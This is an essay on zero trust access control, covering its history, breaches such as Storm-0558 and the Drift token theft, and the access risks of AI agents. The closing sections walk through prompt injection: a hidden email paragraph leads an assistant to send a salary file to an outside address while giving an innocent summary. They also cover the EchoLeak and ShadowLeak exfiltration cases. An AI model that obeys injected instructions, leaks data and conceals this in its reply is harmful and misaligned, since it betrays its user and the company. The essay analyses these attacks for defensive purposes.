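1. Storm-0558 obtained a private key that Microsoft had created in 2016 to sign login tokens for consumer email accounts. When the board finished its review, Microsoft still did not know how.
2. The group used the key to make its own tokens, which identified it as the people whose mail it wanted to read.
3. It presented these tokens to Exchange Online, which serves organisations, so a consumer key should not have worked there. However, Microsoft had begun to publish one list of valid keys for both consumer and business accounts, and had not adequately updated its software libraries to tell them apart.
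4. Exchange Online found that a listed key had signed the token, and opened the mailbox.

The third requirement failed here because the service did not reliably identify the source of the request. It verified that the signature was genuine but not that the key had any authority over a government mailbox. More frequent checks would not have helped, since the forged token would have passed each one. A stricter login policy at the State Department would not have helped either, because instead of logging in, the intruders forged the token that a login normally produces.

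Microsoft had also failed to withdraw its trust in an old signing key, which is a remembered result like any other. It had intended to retire the 2016 key in March 2021, more than two years before the intrusion. Staff replaced consumer keys by hand at the time, and after this process caused a major outage in 2021, they stopped replacing them altogether for fear of another. Microsoft had no automatic alert to warn staff about the age of active keys.

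To cancel the key, Microsoft had to remove it from the list and also clear stored data in various other systems that might still accept credentials derived from it. Clearing the shadow registers in the 1975 model served the same purpose.

An earlier intrusion involved the second requirement, to check in every phase of operation. Microsoft bought Affirmed Networks in 2020 and later gave one of Affirmed's engineers credentials for its corporate network. Storm-0558 had already compromised the engineer's device, and Microsoft did not detect this before it let the device join the network, a step that is part of initialization. In 2021 the group captured a token from the device and used the token to enter Microsoft's network as that employee. Microsoft believes that this intrusion probably led to the later one, but it has no specific evidence of a connection.

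The State Department discovered the 2023 intrusion through a log of each mailbox access, which it had because it paid for a premium licence. Its analysts had written a rule, called "Big Yellow Taxi", to flag applications that accessed mailboxes in unusual ways. The rule had produced false alarms before, but they investigated anyway. Few of the other victims had the log, and few organisations that had it studied it closely. The case supports NIST's preference for decisions that take past behaviour into account, since only the intruders' pattern of access looked wrong.

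The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that other cloud providers had controls that Microsoft lacked. Central login services therefore need not fail in this way, but the damage is very large when one does. In this case, a single key, combined with the validation flaw, gave access to essentially any Exchange Online account.

### Stolen tokens from Drift

The attackers in the Drift case did not have to forge anything. Drift is a marketing product with an AI chat agent, owned by Salesloft. Many customers connected it to Salesforce, where they keep their sales and support records. For each connection, Drift held OAuth tokens that let it read the customer's data without a person present.

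*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how an intruder used these tokens from at least 8 to 18 August 2025. The intruder first ran queries to count the accounts, users and support cases in a company's Salesforce records, then exported large volumes of them and searched the exported data for passwords and for access keys to other cloud services. This is lateral movement between companies, in which an intruder searches support records for credentials as he would search a shared folder in an office network. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

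Larsen and colleagues found no vulnerability in Salesforce's core platform. The tokens were genuine and belonged to an application that each customer had approved. An ordinary OAuth token works for whoever presents it, so Salesforce could tell that a request carried Drift's token but not whether Drift had sent it. The third requirement therefore failed again, although no component malfunctioned during the check.

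The theft itself happened on systems the customers did not control. MWE's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft* reports that intruders had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025. According to CyberScoop, Salesloft did not explain how they got from there to the tokens. A representative of one customer told CyberScoop that Salesloft had passed its security questionnaire, and probably hundreds or thousands of others. A passed questionnaire is also a remembered result of an earlier check, and a weak one, because nobody repeats the check at each request.

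Trend Micro notes that the victims included Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler. All three sell zero trust products, and the last two had contributed to NIST's builds. The stolen data was in Salesforce and the request came from one outside service to another, so the breach does not show that their products failed. It shows that a company can run zero trust for its employees' laptops and still have a connection to its customer records that skips most of the zero trust checks, because no user logs in over that connection and there is no laptop to inspect.

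One victim, SpyCloud, was a former Salesloft customer. Trend Micro infers that nobody deactivated its token when the contract ended; if so, this was a failure of the fourth requirement. For current customers, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens on 20 August, 12 days after the first known use of a stolen token. Revocation that takes effect within a second helps little if nobody notices the theft for 12 days.

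Okta, which sells login services, was also a Drift customer. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* reports that the intruder tried to reach its Salesforce data with a stolen token and failed because Okta accepted connections only from approved network addresses.

This use of addresses is compatible with zero trust because Okta required a valid token as well as the right address. However, the rule would not have stopped an intruder who sent requests from Drift's own servers.

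Intruders used the same method successfully again within months. Starting in late October 2025, they stole valid tokens from Gainsight, another product that connects to Salesforce, and replayed them against an undisclosed number of customers, according to Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight*. Okta says its controls protected it again.

### Flaws in the component that checks

The access product itself can also be the weak point. In *Zero Trust, Total Bust*, a talk at the DEF CON security conference, Cash and Warren (2025) of the British security firm AmberWolf presented flaws in zero trust network access products from Check Point, Netskope and Zscaler. They demonstrated what an attacker could do but did not report a breach of any customer.

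The flaws violated several of the four requirements. Some let an attacker bypass authentication or impersonate a user, so the product would have applied its policy correctly but to the wrong person. Others let a device pass as healthy or as a different device. CISO2CISO reports that one product did not validate signatures on login messages, a flaw similar to the one in Exchange Online. Cash and Warren also found ways to send traffic around the checking component, which violates the first requirement, that the system check every access.

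They also found that attackers could exploit the software that these products install on employees' laptops to report on the laptops' health. Flaws in the software could give an attacker higher privileges on the laptop, and a malicious server could run code on a laptop that connected to it.

Forrester's *Is Zero Trust Canceled?* argues that none of this discredits zero trust. John Kindervag coined the term at Forrester in 2010, so the research firm has some stake in the matter. Its analysts point out that AmberWolf found the kinds of flaws that occur in all software. They compare the products to defective cement, which would not prove that a skyscraper's design was wrong. They also say that a zero trust architecture should have several independent controls, so that the failure of one is not catastrophic.

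This is a fair defence of the design, but companies are protected by the products they run, and complete mediation is a property of running systems. The comparison with cement also understates the problem, because a flaw in the access product can expose every application behind it, whereas a flaw in a payroll application exposes the payroll. Forrester's analysts partly concede this when they describe the reliance on these products to enforce policy correctly as implicit trust that still remains.

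The threat section of the NIST standard identifies the policy decision point as a target. The Exchange Online intrusion showed that the signing key is also a target, because an attacker who holds it doesn't need to compromise the policy engine.

Saltzer and Schroeder's remedy, which they called economy of mechanism, was to keep the protection mechanism small and simple enough for people to inspect line by line. This was hard to achieve even in Multics. A modern access service combines a login system, device software, a network of proxies and links to other vendors' products, and its customers usually can't inspect any of it.

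Centralisation also speeds up repairs. Zscaler fixed a flaw for all its customers on the day AmberWolf reported it, although the fault briefly returned a few days later. When companies run their own equipment, hundreds or thousands of them have to install each fix, and some take months. A company that chooses a central service therefore accepts the risk of a rare failure that affects every customer in order to avoid frequent, smaller ones that take longer to fix.

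### Whether zero trust reduces breaches

Vendors often say that zero trust improves security. In 2021 Microsoft wrote, citing its survey of decision-makers, that organisations with a zero trust approach were "more resilient, responsive, and protected" than those with a traditional perimeter. People who have chosen and paid for a system are poor judges of whether it worked, and they can't observe the attacks that would have happened without it.

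Swif, a vendor, says in *Zero Trust Statistics for 2026* (2026) that organisations with zero trust save an average of $1.76 million per breach compared with those without it, and credits the figure to an annual IBM report. Even if the figure is accurate, it is a correlation. Organisations that can afford to rebuild their access systems probably also have larger security teams and better backups, which would reduce the cost of a breach on their own.

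Average cost per breach is also the wrong measure of whether zero trust reduces losses. Suppose a company suffers nine breaches a year at $100,000 each and one at $5 million. It loses $5.9 million in total, an average of $590,000 per breach. If zero trust prevents the nine small breaches, the total falls to $5 million, but the average rises more than eightfold, to $5 million. The average could also make a system look effective when it prevented no large breaches.

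Gartner's Watts gave a much lower estimate, that a typical zero trust strategy mitigates a quarter or less of an organisation's overall risk. This is an analyst's judgement, not a measurement, but it is consistent with the breaches. Zero trust mostly limits what an intruder can reach after compromising one machine or account, and does much less to protect against a signing key stolen from a supplier.

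None of these surveys, audits and incident reports compares similar organisations or offices that differ only in whether they use zero trust. Such a comparison would be difficult. If 5% of companies suffer a serious breach each year and zero trust halves that rate, a study would need about 900 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year. The companies would also have to accept random assignment and report their breaches honestly.

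A single large company could run a cheaper test by moving its offices to zero trust in random order, running the same simulated attack in each office, and counting how many further machines the testers reached. This would measure the effect on lateral movement, though not on total losses. Watts says that zero trust should reduce lateral movement and that existing security metrics often miss this reduction.

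The Drift theft is the closest thing to a natural experiment in the public record, because the same intruder tried tokens from the same source against many companies in the same few weeks. Okta's address rule kept the attempt there from becoming a breach. However, Okta is describing its own success, and one company's experience is thin evidence. It also supports only the address rule, which a company could adopt without a zero trust programme and which many companies with such programmes had not applied to Drift.

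## Is zero trust a new idea or a new name for older practice?

In the 1990s, firewalls already enforced rules like the address rule that protected Okta. Critics of zero trust argue that its other ideas and most of its parts also existed long before the term appeared in 2010, and that vendors have since sold them under a new name.

Rose and colleagues concede in the NIST standard that the concept existed before the term, that many organisations already have elements of a zero trust architecture, and that zero trust is an evolution of existing security strategies. Their short history starts with military and industry plans from the 2000s, but MIT had built much of the idea about twenty years earlier.

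### Kerberos and the untrusted workstation

In the 1980s, MIT's Project Athena gave undergraduates networked computers. Neuman and Steiner, in *Authentication of Unknown Entities on an Insecure Network of Untrusted Workstations*, report that it had more than 750 computers on 30 subnets and over 5,000 active users. Anyone using a workstation had complete control of it and could easily gain unlimited permissions on it.

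Existing network software was not secure when users controlled their own workstations. When someone on a shared Berkeley UNIX machine sent a file to a network printer, the print service relied on that machine to identify the user correctly. That was reasonable when professional staff ran the machine, but a student with her own workstation could install a modified version of the operating system that reported any name she chose.

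MIT's solution was Kerberos, a login service that Miller, Neuman and colleagues (1988) set out in *Kerberos Authentication and Authorization System*. Suppose a student wants to print an essay. When she logs in, her workstation uses her password to unlock a first ticket from the Kerberos server, then destroys its copy of the password. The workstation uses this ticket to get a second one, which works only for the print service. Kerberos encrypts the second ticket with a key that only Kerberos and the print service have. The print service decrypts the ticket and checks the name inside against its own list of permitted users. She needs a different ticket to collect her mail.

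Each ticket travels with a freshly timestamped message, so anyone who copies both from the network has only a few minutes to reuse them. Being on the campus network does not help the student or an impostor.

Kerberos met the other requirements of complete mediation less well. It identified the student when her connection opened, and the identification stayed valid until the connection closed. Some services might then accept anything that arrived on the connection from her network address. Miller and colleagues listed withdrawing access during a login session as a possible later feature.

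Changes to accounts were also slow to spread. Staff updated a master database, which sent complete copies to the login servers a few times a day. Suppose the copies went out every six hours and tickets lasted eight. If MIT closed an account just after one copy went out, the user could log in almost six hours later and use the new ticket for another eight, nearly 14 hours after the account was closed. A service could shut the user out sooner by removing them from its own list.

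Miller and colleagues considered the Athena environment unsuitable for bank transactions, student grades and other sensitive data.

### A firewall on every machine

Bellovin's *Distributed Firewalls* (1999) addressed the corporate version of the problem. A conventional firewall treats everyone on one side of it as trustworthy. By the late 1990s, companies had let business partners into their networks, and employees working from home were outside with machines that needed protection.

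Bellovin proposed keeping one central policy but enforcing it on every machine. An administrator writes the rules, and the software that already distributes updates delivers them to each computer. The computer then accepts or rejects incoming traffic based on those rules and the sender's cryptographic certificate, wherever either machine is.

In Bellovin's email example, the company's mail gateway accepts mail connections from anyone, but every other machine accepts them only from the gateway, which it recognises by certificate. Behind a conventional firewall, an intruder who took over one desktop could attack the mail software on all the others. Under Bellovin's rules, the intruder can't connect to that software, which limits lateral movement.

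Bellovin also anticipated the use of device state. In his scheme, the administrator sends out the patch for a flawed program together with a new certificate. Only machines with the newer certificate then count as "inside", so an unpatched computer has fewer privileges even if it is in the head office. He also suggested that certificates could contain code to check a machine's configuration before letting the machine use them. He acknowledged that, without tamper-resistant hardware, a determined user could defeat this check.

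He wanted to keep firewalls. Nine of the 13 security advisories issued in 1998 by CERT, a response centre, concerned buffer overflows, a programming error that can let attackers run their own code. Authentication does not remove such errors, but restricting who may connect keeps most attackers away from the faulty program. Google's proxy protects old internal applications in the same way.

The distributed firewall still differs substantially from BeyondCorp. It mostly identifies machines rather than their users, and its rules govern types of connection. Bellovin's sample policy also lets any inside machine open any outgoing connection.

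### Black core, the Jericho Forum and XACML

Rose and colleagues begin their history of zero trust with the "black core", a strategy of the US Defense Department and its Defense Information Systems Agency. In military cryptography "black" refers to encrypted data, and the plan was to encrypt traffic before it crossed the network's shared core. Rose and colleagues describe the strategy as a shift from guarding a perimeter to securing individual transactions, and cite a 2007 document. Zscaler's *Why tell the story of zero trust?*, a vendor's timeline, says the model had trouble gaining adoption.

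The Jericho Forum, an international security consortium, had been making a similar case in public since 2004. It called the idea "de-perimeterization", which meant limiting trust based on network location and no longer relying on one fixed defence around a large network. The Forum offered principles, which it called commandments, and left the mechanism to others. According to Zscaler, it declared de-perimeterization a "fact" in 2013 and disbanded. TechTarget's *The history and evolution of zero-trust security* reports that the Forum is now part of The Open Group's Security Forum.

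The two main components of NIST's design, the policy decision point and the policy enforcement point, also have an older source. In a footnote, Rose and colleagues trace them to version 2.0 of XACML, a standard from the industry body OASIS. XACML provides a common language for access rules and a common format for the requests that enforcement points send. For example, an application might send a request for a user in human resources to read a personnel record, and the decision point would return either permit or deny. Many applications can share one set of rules in this way if each has an enforcement point built into it.

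### What Kindervag proposed in 2010

The name "zero trust" is newer than the practice. ISC2's *15 Years of Zero Trust* (2025) reports general agreement that the term originated in September 2010 with John Kindervag, then an analyst at the research firm Forrester. The report credited with introducing it is *No More Chewy Centers* (Kindervag, 2010).

Kindervag's main example is Philip Cummings, who worked on the help desk of a company that supplied software to credit bureaus. He had access to the bureaus' passwords and subscription codes, and a criminal group offered him $60 for each credit report. He left the job in 2000, but a laptop he had programmed kept downloading reports for his partners until 2002. They stole about 30,000 identities, and the direct loss was at least $2.7 million.

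The codes evidently kept working for two years after their user had any right to them, so the case is a clear failure to update remembered results. Kindervag takes a different lesson from it, which is that companies trust insiders and don't watch what they do. He proposes three concepts:

- Secure all access to resources, regardless of location.
- Give users the least privilege they need, and enforce this strictly.
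- Inspect and log all traffic, inside the network as well as at its edge.

A second report, *Build Security Into Your Network's DNA* (Kindervag, 2010), turns these concepts into a network design. A single powerful device at the centre, the segmentation gateway, does the jobs of a firewall, an intrusion prevention system, an access control system and several other products. Separate segments surround it, each holding one kind of resource, such as web servers or cardholder data. Traffic between segments passes through the gateway, which also copies it to another segment for analysis.

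This design is quite different from Google's. A server's place in the network still determines which rules apply to it. If an administrator puts a database server in the web segment by mistake, for example, it receives no database traffic, because the gateway allows only web traffic into that segment. Two web servers in the same segment can presumably also reach each other without crossing the gateway, which leaves an implicit trust zone the size of the segment. Kindervag also says little about the condition of the user's laptop, which accounts for half of Google's checks.

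He also trusts monitoring traffic more than identifying users. He writes that identity in computer systems is "ultimately unknowable", and that placing controls on every application in a large organisation would not scale, so it is easier to reconstruct what people did from the network traffic. Unless the inspecting device can decrypt that traffic, this conflicts with his first concept, which he expects will often require encrypted tunnels. Bellovin had already named encryption as a threat to conventional firewalls for the same reason.

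Even the image in Kindervag's title was already in circulation. He calls it an old saying that a network should be like an M&M, hard outside and soft inside. Bellovin (2005) had complained of "a sort of crunchy shell around a soft, chewy center" on a slide in *Moving Application Security*, where the phrase was already in quotation marks.

### The complaint about the name

Virgil Gligor, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, is the best-known academic among the critics. His talk *Zero Trust in Zero Trust?* (Gligor, 2022) calls zero trust a "buzzword" in its subtitle. According to SoS-VO's *Zero Trust in Zero Trust*, a summary of his technical report, his main argument is that an organisation could do without trust only by proving every security property of its network "with absolute certainty", which nobody can do.

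Saltzer and Schroeder had seen the same difficulty in 1975. Gligor's argument seems right as an objection to the term "zero trust". It is a weaker objection to the NIST design, because Rose and colleagues speak only of minimizing uncertainty and shrinking trust zones. A company that cuts the number of machines an intruder can reach from 5,000 to 50 has gained a great deal, even though the name of its programme is inaccurate.

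Chiang and Maya, who gave a talk at the NorthSec security conference in 2022 and later wrote it up, ask whether the industry has really adopted zero trust principles or has "thrown a few identity aware proxies on the problem and called it a day". They support the principles of zero trust, which they define as requiring users and devices to prove themselves at every access attempt, but object to what vendors sell under that name.

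Chiang and Maya describe four levels of adoption. A company at level 1 has a VPN and lists of its users and devices. At level 2 it controls access to each application separately, and they think most security-focused companies have got no further than this. At level 3 the condition of the device affects access, and vendors usually call this zero trust. At level 4 a company would adjust access to the current risk for all its users, devices and applications, which they say nobody has fully achieved.

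Some of the reasons are mundane. An outside service such as Salesforce is hard to place behind a company's proxy, and a printer can't prove that it started up with unmodified software. A laptop also reports its own condition, so an intruder who controls it can make it report that nothing is wrong. Bellovin raised nearly the same problem in 1999.

### The idea, the mechanism and the practice

The claim that zero trust is nothing new can be about the idea, the mechanism or what organisations do, and the evidence differs for each.

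The idea predates Kindervag's 2010 work on zero trust. Kerberos was designed in the 1980s on the assumption that a network and the machines on it might be hostile, and Bellovin argued in 1999 that certificates were a better basis for access than network position. The Jericho Forum campaigned on the point for years. Kindervag says in a note that zero trust builds on the Forum's ideas, and he describes his network design as a way to make de-perimeterization "actionable".

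The mechanism is a closer call.

| Design | Does location alone earn trust? | Condition of the device | Who sets the rules | When the check happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kerberos, 1988 | No | Ignored | Each service, for its own users | When a connection opens |
| Bellovin's distributed firewall, 1999 | No, where machines have certificates | Patch level, shown by the certificate's version | A central administrator | At each packet |
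| Kindervag's network, 2010 | No, but a server's segment determines its rules | Hardly discussed | A central administrator | When traffic crosses between segments |
| BeyondCorp, 2014 | No | Trust tier from an inventory | Central staff and application owners | At each web request |

Every entry for BeyondCorp has some precedent, but no older design combines them. For example, Bellovin could already distinguish machines that had installed a certain patch from those that had not, and an administrator could stop accepting particular certificates. Google's inventory tracks far more about each laptop and can lower a single laptop's level of trust almost at once. The difference is one of degree, but it is large, because a certificate version cannot show that a laptop was stolen this morning.

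The case that zero trust is a real change is stronger for shared policy. Miller and colleagues considered storing all permissions in Kerberos or having a separate central service certify who was on which list. They rejected the first option because it would have put a large, constantly changing database inside a small, highly secure one, and the second because it would have required a complicated and possibly fragile set of protocols. They left authorization to each service, on the principle that its managers know best who should use it.

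Google centralized the decision about who may enter an application but, like MIT, left each application to control what users could do inside it. Its security team could therefore impose a new rule on every application behind the proxy at once. Under Kerberos or the perimeter model, somebody would have had to change every application's list. XACML offered the same benefit in principle, but adding an enforcement point in front of an application takes much less work than adding one inside it.

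Rose and colleagues defend zero trust on similar grounds. They write that federal programmes had been urging agencies toward the same goal for over a decade, but the systems of the time could apply only fairly fixed rules at a few large choke points. Later technology made it possible to evaluate individual requests against changing information.

Zero trust also goes further than older practice in exposing internal applications to the internet. MIT's services were already reachable from many campus machines that the university did not control, but MIT kept grades and other sensitive records out of the environment. Google published the address of the site where its engineers review source code and relied on the proxy to block everyone else. Few companies in 2010 would have been confident enough to expose their most valuable data this way.

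Most organisations did not already practise zero trust, though they often had the parts. Windows networks have used Kerberos for logins since 2000, so a typical company had a system that issued a separate ticket for each service. But it usually ran that system inside a perimeter that let any desktop connect to nearly any server. Even Google, with more engineers than almost any other company, trusted its internal network until an attack made it reconsider, and it then needed years to move everyone off that network.

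Organisations that have done this work have therefore changed their practice, though a typical programme covers half or less of the environment. If a company has bought one access product and left its other systems alone, it is fair to call its zero trust a new name for older practice.

### Descent from the 1975 paper

Zero trust resembles complete mediation in moving checks back towards each resource, but there is little sign that its designers went back to Saltzer and Schroeder to revive the idea. Neither of Kindervag's reports cites their 1975 paper. His notes credit the Jericho Forum and Richard Bejtlich, who wrote a book on monitoring networks for intruders. The 1975 paper is also missing from the reference lists of NIST SP 800-207 and Bellovin's 1999 article.

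Missing citations are weak evidence on their own, because analysts' reports and government standards tend to cite recent practical documents, and textbook ideas are often used without credit. Kindervag's report and the NIST standard both use "least privilege", one of the eight principles of 1975, as a phrase that needs no explanation. The "always invoked" rule in NIST's text on cloud applications also comes from older work, the reference monitor.

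The content of the documents is better evidence that they were not based on the 1975 text. A document based on it would probably have kept its most distinctive demand, that a system check access in every phase of operation, but neither Kindervag's three concepts nor NIST's seven tenets mention this. Kindervag also says that identity is unknowable, which conflicts with the 1975 demand for a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and he shows no awareness of disagreeing with anyone.

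Kerberos has a much more direct connection. Saltzer was the technical director of Project Athena and co-wrote the Kerberos plan with three others, although colleagues gave Miller and Neuman most of the credit for the design. Kerberos was based on a protocol by Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder, Saltzer's co-author on the 1975 paper. So the two men who stated complete mediation for one shared computer both contributed to the first major attempt to identify users reliably across an untrusted network. But NIST's history of zero trust omits Kerberos, and Chiang and Maya trace the general principles to BeyondCorp.

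It is therefore safer to say only that zero trust resembles older practice. People who face the same problem may well arrive at similar answers. If an intruder may control any machine on the network, a check at the network's edge is not enough, and the obvious place for another is close to the data.

### A label without a test

Kerberos is a protocol, so a programmer can test whether a product supports it by checking whether a ticket from one supplier's server works with another supplier's service. Zero trust has no equivalent test because NIST offers principles rather than a specification.

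This matters most when an organisation buys something. Kindervag advised readers to put zero trust requirements into every request for proposals on networking or security, and to press their vendors about it. If a buyer asks only for "support for zero trust", almost any supplier can say yes. A VPN maker can point to its login check, a firewall maker to its internal segments, and a monitoring tool maker to Kindervag's third concept. All three answers would be honest, but a company could buy all three products and still have a payroll server that trusts every machine in its segment.

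Rose and colleagues (2020) surveyed vendors and found no common vocabulary, which made it hard for agencies to write coherent requirements. They also found no single supplier with everything a zero trust architecture needs. They offered their own terms as a neutral starting point, but Shore, Zeadally and Keshariya (2021) then proposed a new set of tenets and an enhanced model in *Zero Trust*.

The definitions still disagree on the basic question of whether access decisions may consider network location. NIST lists it among the facts that a policy may take into account. Chiang and Maya leave the network out of the decision, and call it a step backwards when a company admits employees to an outside service only from its own addresses. Okta's rule for Drift worked in a similar way and apparently stopped a theft. That rule could count as good zero trust practice under NIST's definition and as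 a lapse under Chiang and Maya's.

The best argument that zero trust added something new is that its name persuaded companies where better-defined work had not. Bellovin's design was more precise than anything in Kindervag's reports, but most companies kept trusting their internal networks. Black core made little headway even with the Defense Department's backing. A chief executive can remember the phrase "zero trust" and understand from it roughly what to stop doing.

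Kindervag suggested that budgets for traditional security upgrades might be more attractive if security staff presented them under the concept of zero trust. Forrester also promoted the model to government in a submission to NIST. Computerworld's *What is Zero Trust?* (2018) reports that by January 2018 Chase Cunningham, another of the firm's analysts, was saying that 17 of every 20 calls he took were about zero trust. In 2021 a presidential order required federal agencies to plan for zero trust by name.

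Cunningham's figure shows interest only among people who call a Forrester analyst. *A Look Back At Zero Trust*, which says that older approaches "aren't cutting it", is a defence by Forrester, the firm that introduced the term. The presidential order is better evidence, because a government can hardly give thousands of officials a deadline for something that has no name. But the order followed the SolarWinds intrusions, and companies were already moving their applications to the cloud and their staff out of the office, so some of the money would have gone into access control under any name. Some of the money that the name did attract went to products that changed little.

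An organisation can use the name "zero trust" to win a budget and still test a supplier's product against specific requirements. It could ask how many seconds the product takes to start refusing requests after an administrator disables an account, and whether it updates permissions as quickly when a user changes jobs. It could also ask for a list of every route to the data that bypasses the product.

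## What changes when the requester is an AI agent?

A company can close every route around its access checks and still lose data when the requests come from an AI agent. The simplest way to set up an agent is to let it use an employee's login. The agent's requests then carry the employee's token and may come from her managed laptop. An access proxy can correctly confirm who she is, which group she belongs to and whether the laptop is healthy, but these checks don't establish what she asked the agent to do.

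Google's old applications had ambient authority because of the network they were on. Valente and Zalewski apply the term to an agent that receives all of its user's permissions, which are often broader than the user needs.

Excess permissions often do little harm when only a person holds them, because people rarely look through folders unrelated to their work. Saltzer and Schroeder counted ignorance among the things that can protect information. An agent with a search tool weakens that protection because it can find and open a file that its user didn't know existed.

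### The compiler that overwrote the bills

Programs misused permissions they legitimately held long before AI agents existed. Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* describes a case from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. Customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, and could give it the name of a file for debugging information. The compiler also recorded statistics about its use in a file in the system directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to that directory.

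The company's billing file was in the same directory. One customer learned the file's name and specified it as the compiler's debugging output file. When the compiler tried to open the file, the operating system confirmed that the compiler could write there, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

The operating system checked the access, and the compiler had permission. But the permission was meant for the statistics, and the compiler used it on behalf of a customer who had no right to the billing file. Hardy calls such a program a confused deputy. The compiler "serves two masters" and had no way to indicate whose authority it was using for each request.

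Hardy points out that the code for writing debugging output was correct until Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission. Checking file names would have been a poor fix, because the directory held other sensitive files and some customers might have had a legitimate reason to write there. Tymshare added a way for the compiler to choose between its own authority and the customer's, but some applications soon needed more than two sources of authority.

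Hardy preferred to solve this with capabilities, the unforgeable tickets that Saltzer and Schroeder had compared with access control lists. The customer would give the compiler a ticket instead of a file name. The ticket would both identify the output file and authorize the compiler to write to it. A customer without a ticket for the billing file could not have sent the output there.

Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), an article from a security vendor, recommends capabilities for AI agents for the same reason. Capabilities work well when the user can name in advance the files a task requires. They are harder to use when an employee asks an agent to find out why the company paid an invoice twice, because finding the relevant files is part of the task.

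### One hostile email

Suppose the woman from human resources has an AI assistant that can read her email and files and open web pages. A stranger sends her a job application that includes a paragraph in white text on a white background. She then asks the assistant to summarise the new applications.

1. The assistant requests her new mail. The mail server verifies her token and the state of her laptop, and returns the messages.
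2. The assistant's language model processes the application, including the hidden paragraph. The paragraph asks for the company's salary file and tells the reader to send the contents to an outside web address. The model follows these instructions.
3. The assistant requests the salary file. The file server finds her name on the access control list and returns the file.
4. The assistant opens a page at the stranger's address and includes the salaries in the request. The company's firewall lets employees connect outwards, so the request goes through.
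5. The assistant gives her a summary of the applications that contains nothing unusual.

Each check returned the result the company's policy required. A second factor would not have helped, because she really had logged in, nor would faster revocation, because nobody had withdrawn any permission. The company could remove her from the salary file's access list, but she needs the file for her work.

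Willison (2025) calls the combination behind such leaks the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send data out. An assistant that lacked any one of these could not have leaked the salaries this way. But its user wants it to read her files and mail, and many tasks also require web access.

The fourth step is the easiest to restrict, though restrictions can have gaps. Willison (2026) describes a rule that lets Anthropic's Claude assistant fetch only web addresses that the user entered or its search tool returned. Ayush Paul found a hole in this design and used it to extract private information.

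### Text that acts as a program

The leak begins in the second step, when the model treats part of a document as an instruction, an attack called prompt injection. The access control systems that Saltzer and Schroeder described had separate permissions for reading a file and executing it as a program, so a file's owner could let a program read the file without letting the file's contents control the machine.

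A language model does not separate instructions from data as firmly as conventional software does. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains that models treat everything in a prompt as a potential instruction, and that software cannot clean free text as strictly as it can clean structured input, such as a date or an account number. A human resources employee has to let her AI assistant read applications from strangers, but the mail server has no permission setting that lets the assistant read an application while preventing it from following instructions in the text.

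People also fall for deceptive messages, but a stranger who writes to her directly has to persuade her to send the salaries, and she may well notice that the request is odd. In the example, she can't notice because she never sees the request.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their email and documents. Ravia (2025) disclosed it for Aim Labs, the research group that found it, in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, and calls the technique an "LLM Scope Violation" (LLM stands for large language model).

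According to Reddy and Gujral, the attacker needed no account at the company and no way to query Copilot. He sent an employee an email with instructions written to look like ordinary business text. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve that email along with internal material. The instructions made Copilot format sensitive details in its answer so that the employee's software sent them out when it displayed the answer, without a click from the employee.

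Copilot was permitted to read the emails and files that the employee could read, and the attack used only that access. Checking the employee's permission again for every file would therefore not have prevented the leak.

Reddy and Gujral nevertheless call the attack "full privilege escalation". This is accurate for the attacker, who started with no permissions and ended up with internal data, but Copilot's own permissions never grew. The safeguards on Copilot's input and output failed. Software for detecting hostile instructions missed the email, and a filter on outgoing links missed the link. The data then left through a Microsoft service on a list of approved addresses. That list relied on location much as a firewall does, because it allowed the first destination without checking where the data would go next.

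Aim Labs reported the EchoLeak flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, before the public announcement in June. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used it against customers, so EchoLeak shows only that the attack was possible in a widely used product. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft scored its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

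Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak as the first known prompt injection to extract data from an AI system in commercial use. Willison considered it an extended variant of attacks he had already seen demonstrated in a dozen products.

ShadowLeak, another case in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. Hidden instructions in an email could make the agent collect private data from the inbox and send it to an attacker's address. The outgoing request came from the agent's servers, so a company that monitored its employees' browsers and laptops might have found no trace of it. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and a fix followed in early August. There is no public evidence of victims here either.

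### After the data has been released

Complete mediation covers the release of data but not its use afterwards, a limit that Saltzer and Schroeder illustrated with the tax adviser. In the email example, the file server checked that the woman from human resources was allowed to read the salary file, but that check did not cover what the assistant then did with the figures.

Here the company needs what Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary calls confinement, which means letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that it cannot release the data. They mention one partial mechanism from the time, in which the ADEPT system tracked the classification of every input used to create a file and gave the file the highest one.

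If the assistant's output carried such labels, anything it wrote after opening the salary file would count as salary data, and a gateway could stop it from leaving the company. The gateway would also block a harmless reply to an applicant if the assistant wrote it later in the same session. A company that applied the labels strictly would therefore block much legitimate work.

The outgoing web request is itself an access to a resource, so complete mediation already requires a check on it, and a company should carry one out. But a check at that point has only an address and some text to examine. The salary file's access control list does not carry over to the copy of its contents in the assistant's working memory. Detecting salaries in the text therefore requires either a record of what the assistant read earlier or a way to recognise the figures even if the assistant has reworded or encoded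 them.

The same limit applies to people, since anyone who is allowed to read a file can usually repeat what it says. Companies deal with this partly through contracts and the threat of dismissal. Neither works on an agent, and the employee whose permissions it used may have done nothing wrong.

### Whom the request comes from

Reliably identifying the source of each request becomes harder when one agent instructs another. Suppose the woman from human resources asks her assistant how much the Lisbon office spends on wages. The assistant passes the question to the finance department's payroll agent, which queries the database. She is allowed to see the salaries of the 200 people in Lisbon, but the payroll agent serves many departments and is allowed to read the salaries of all 5,000 employees.

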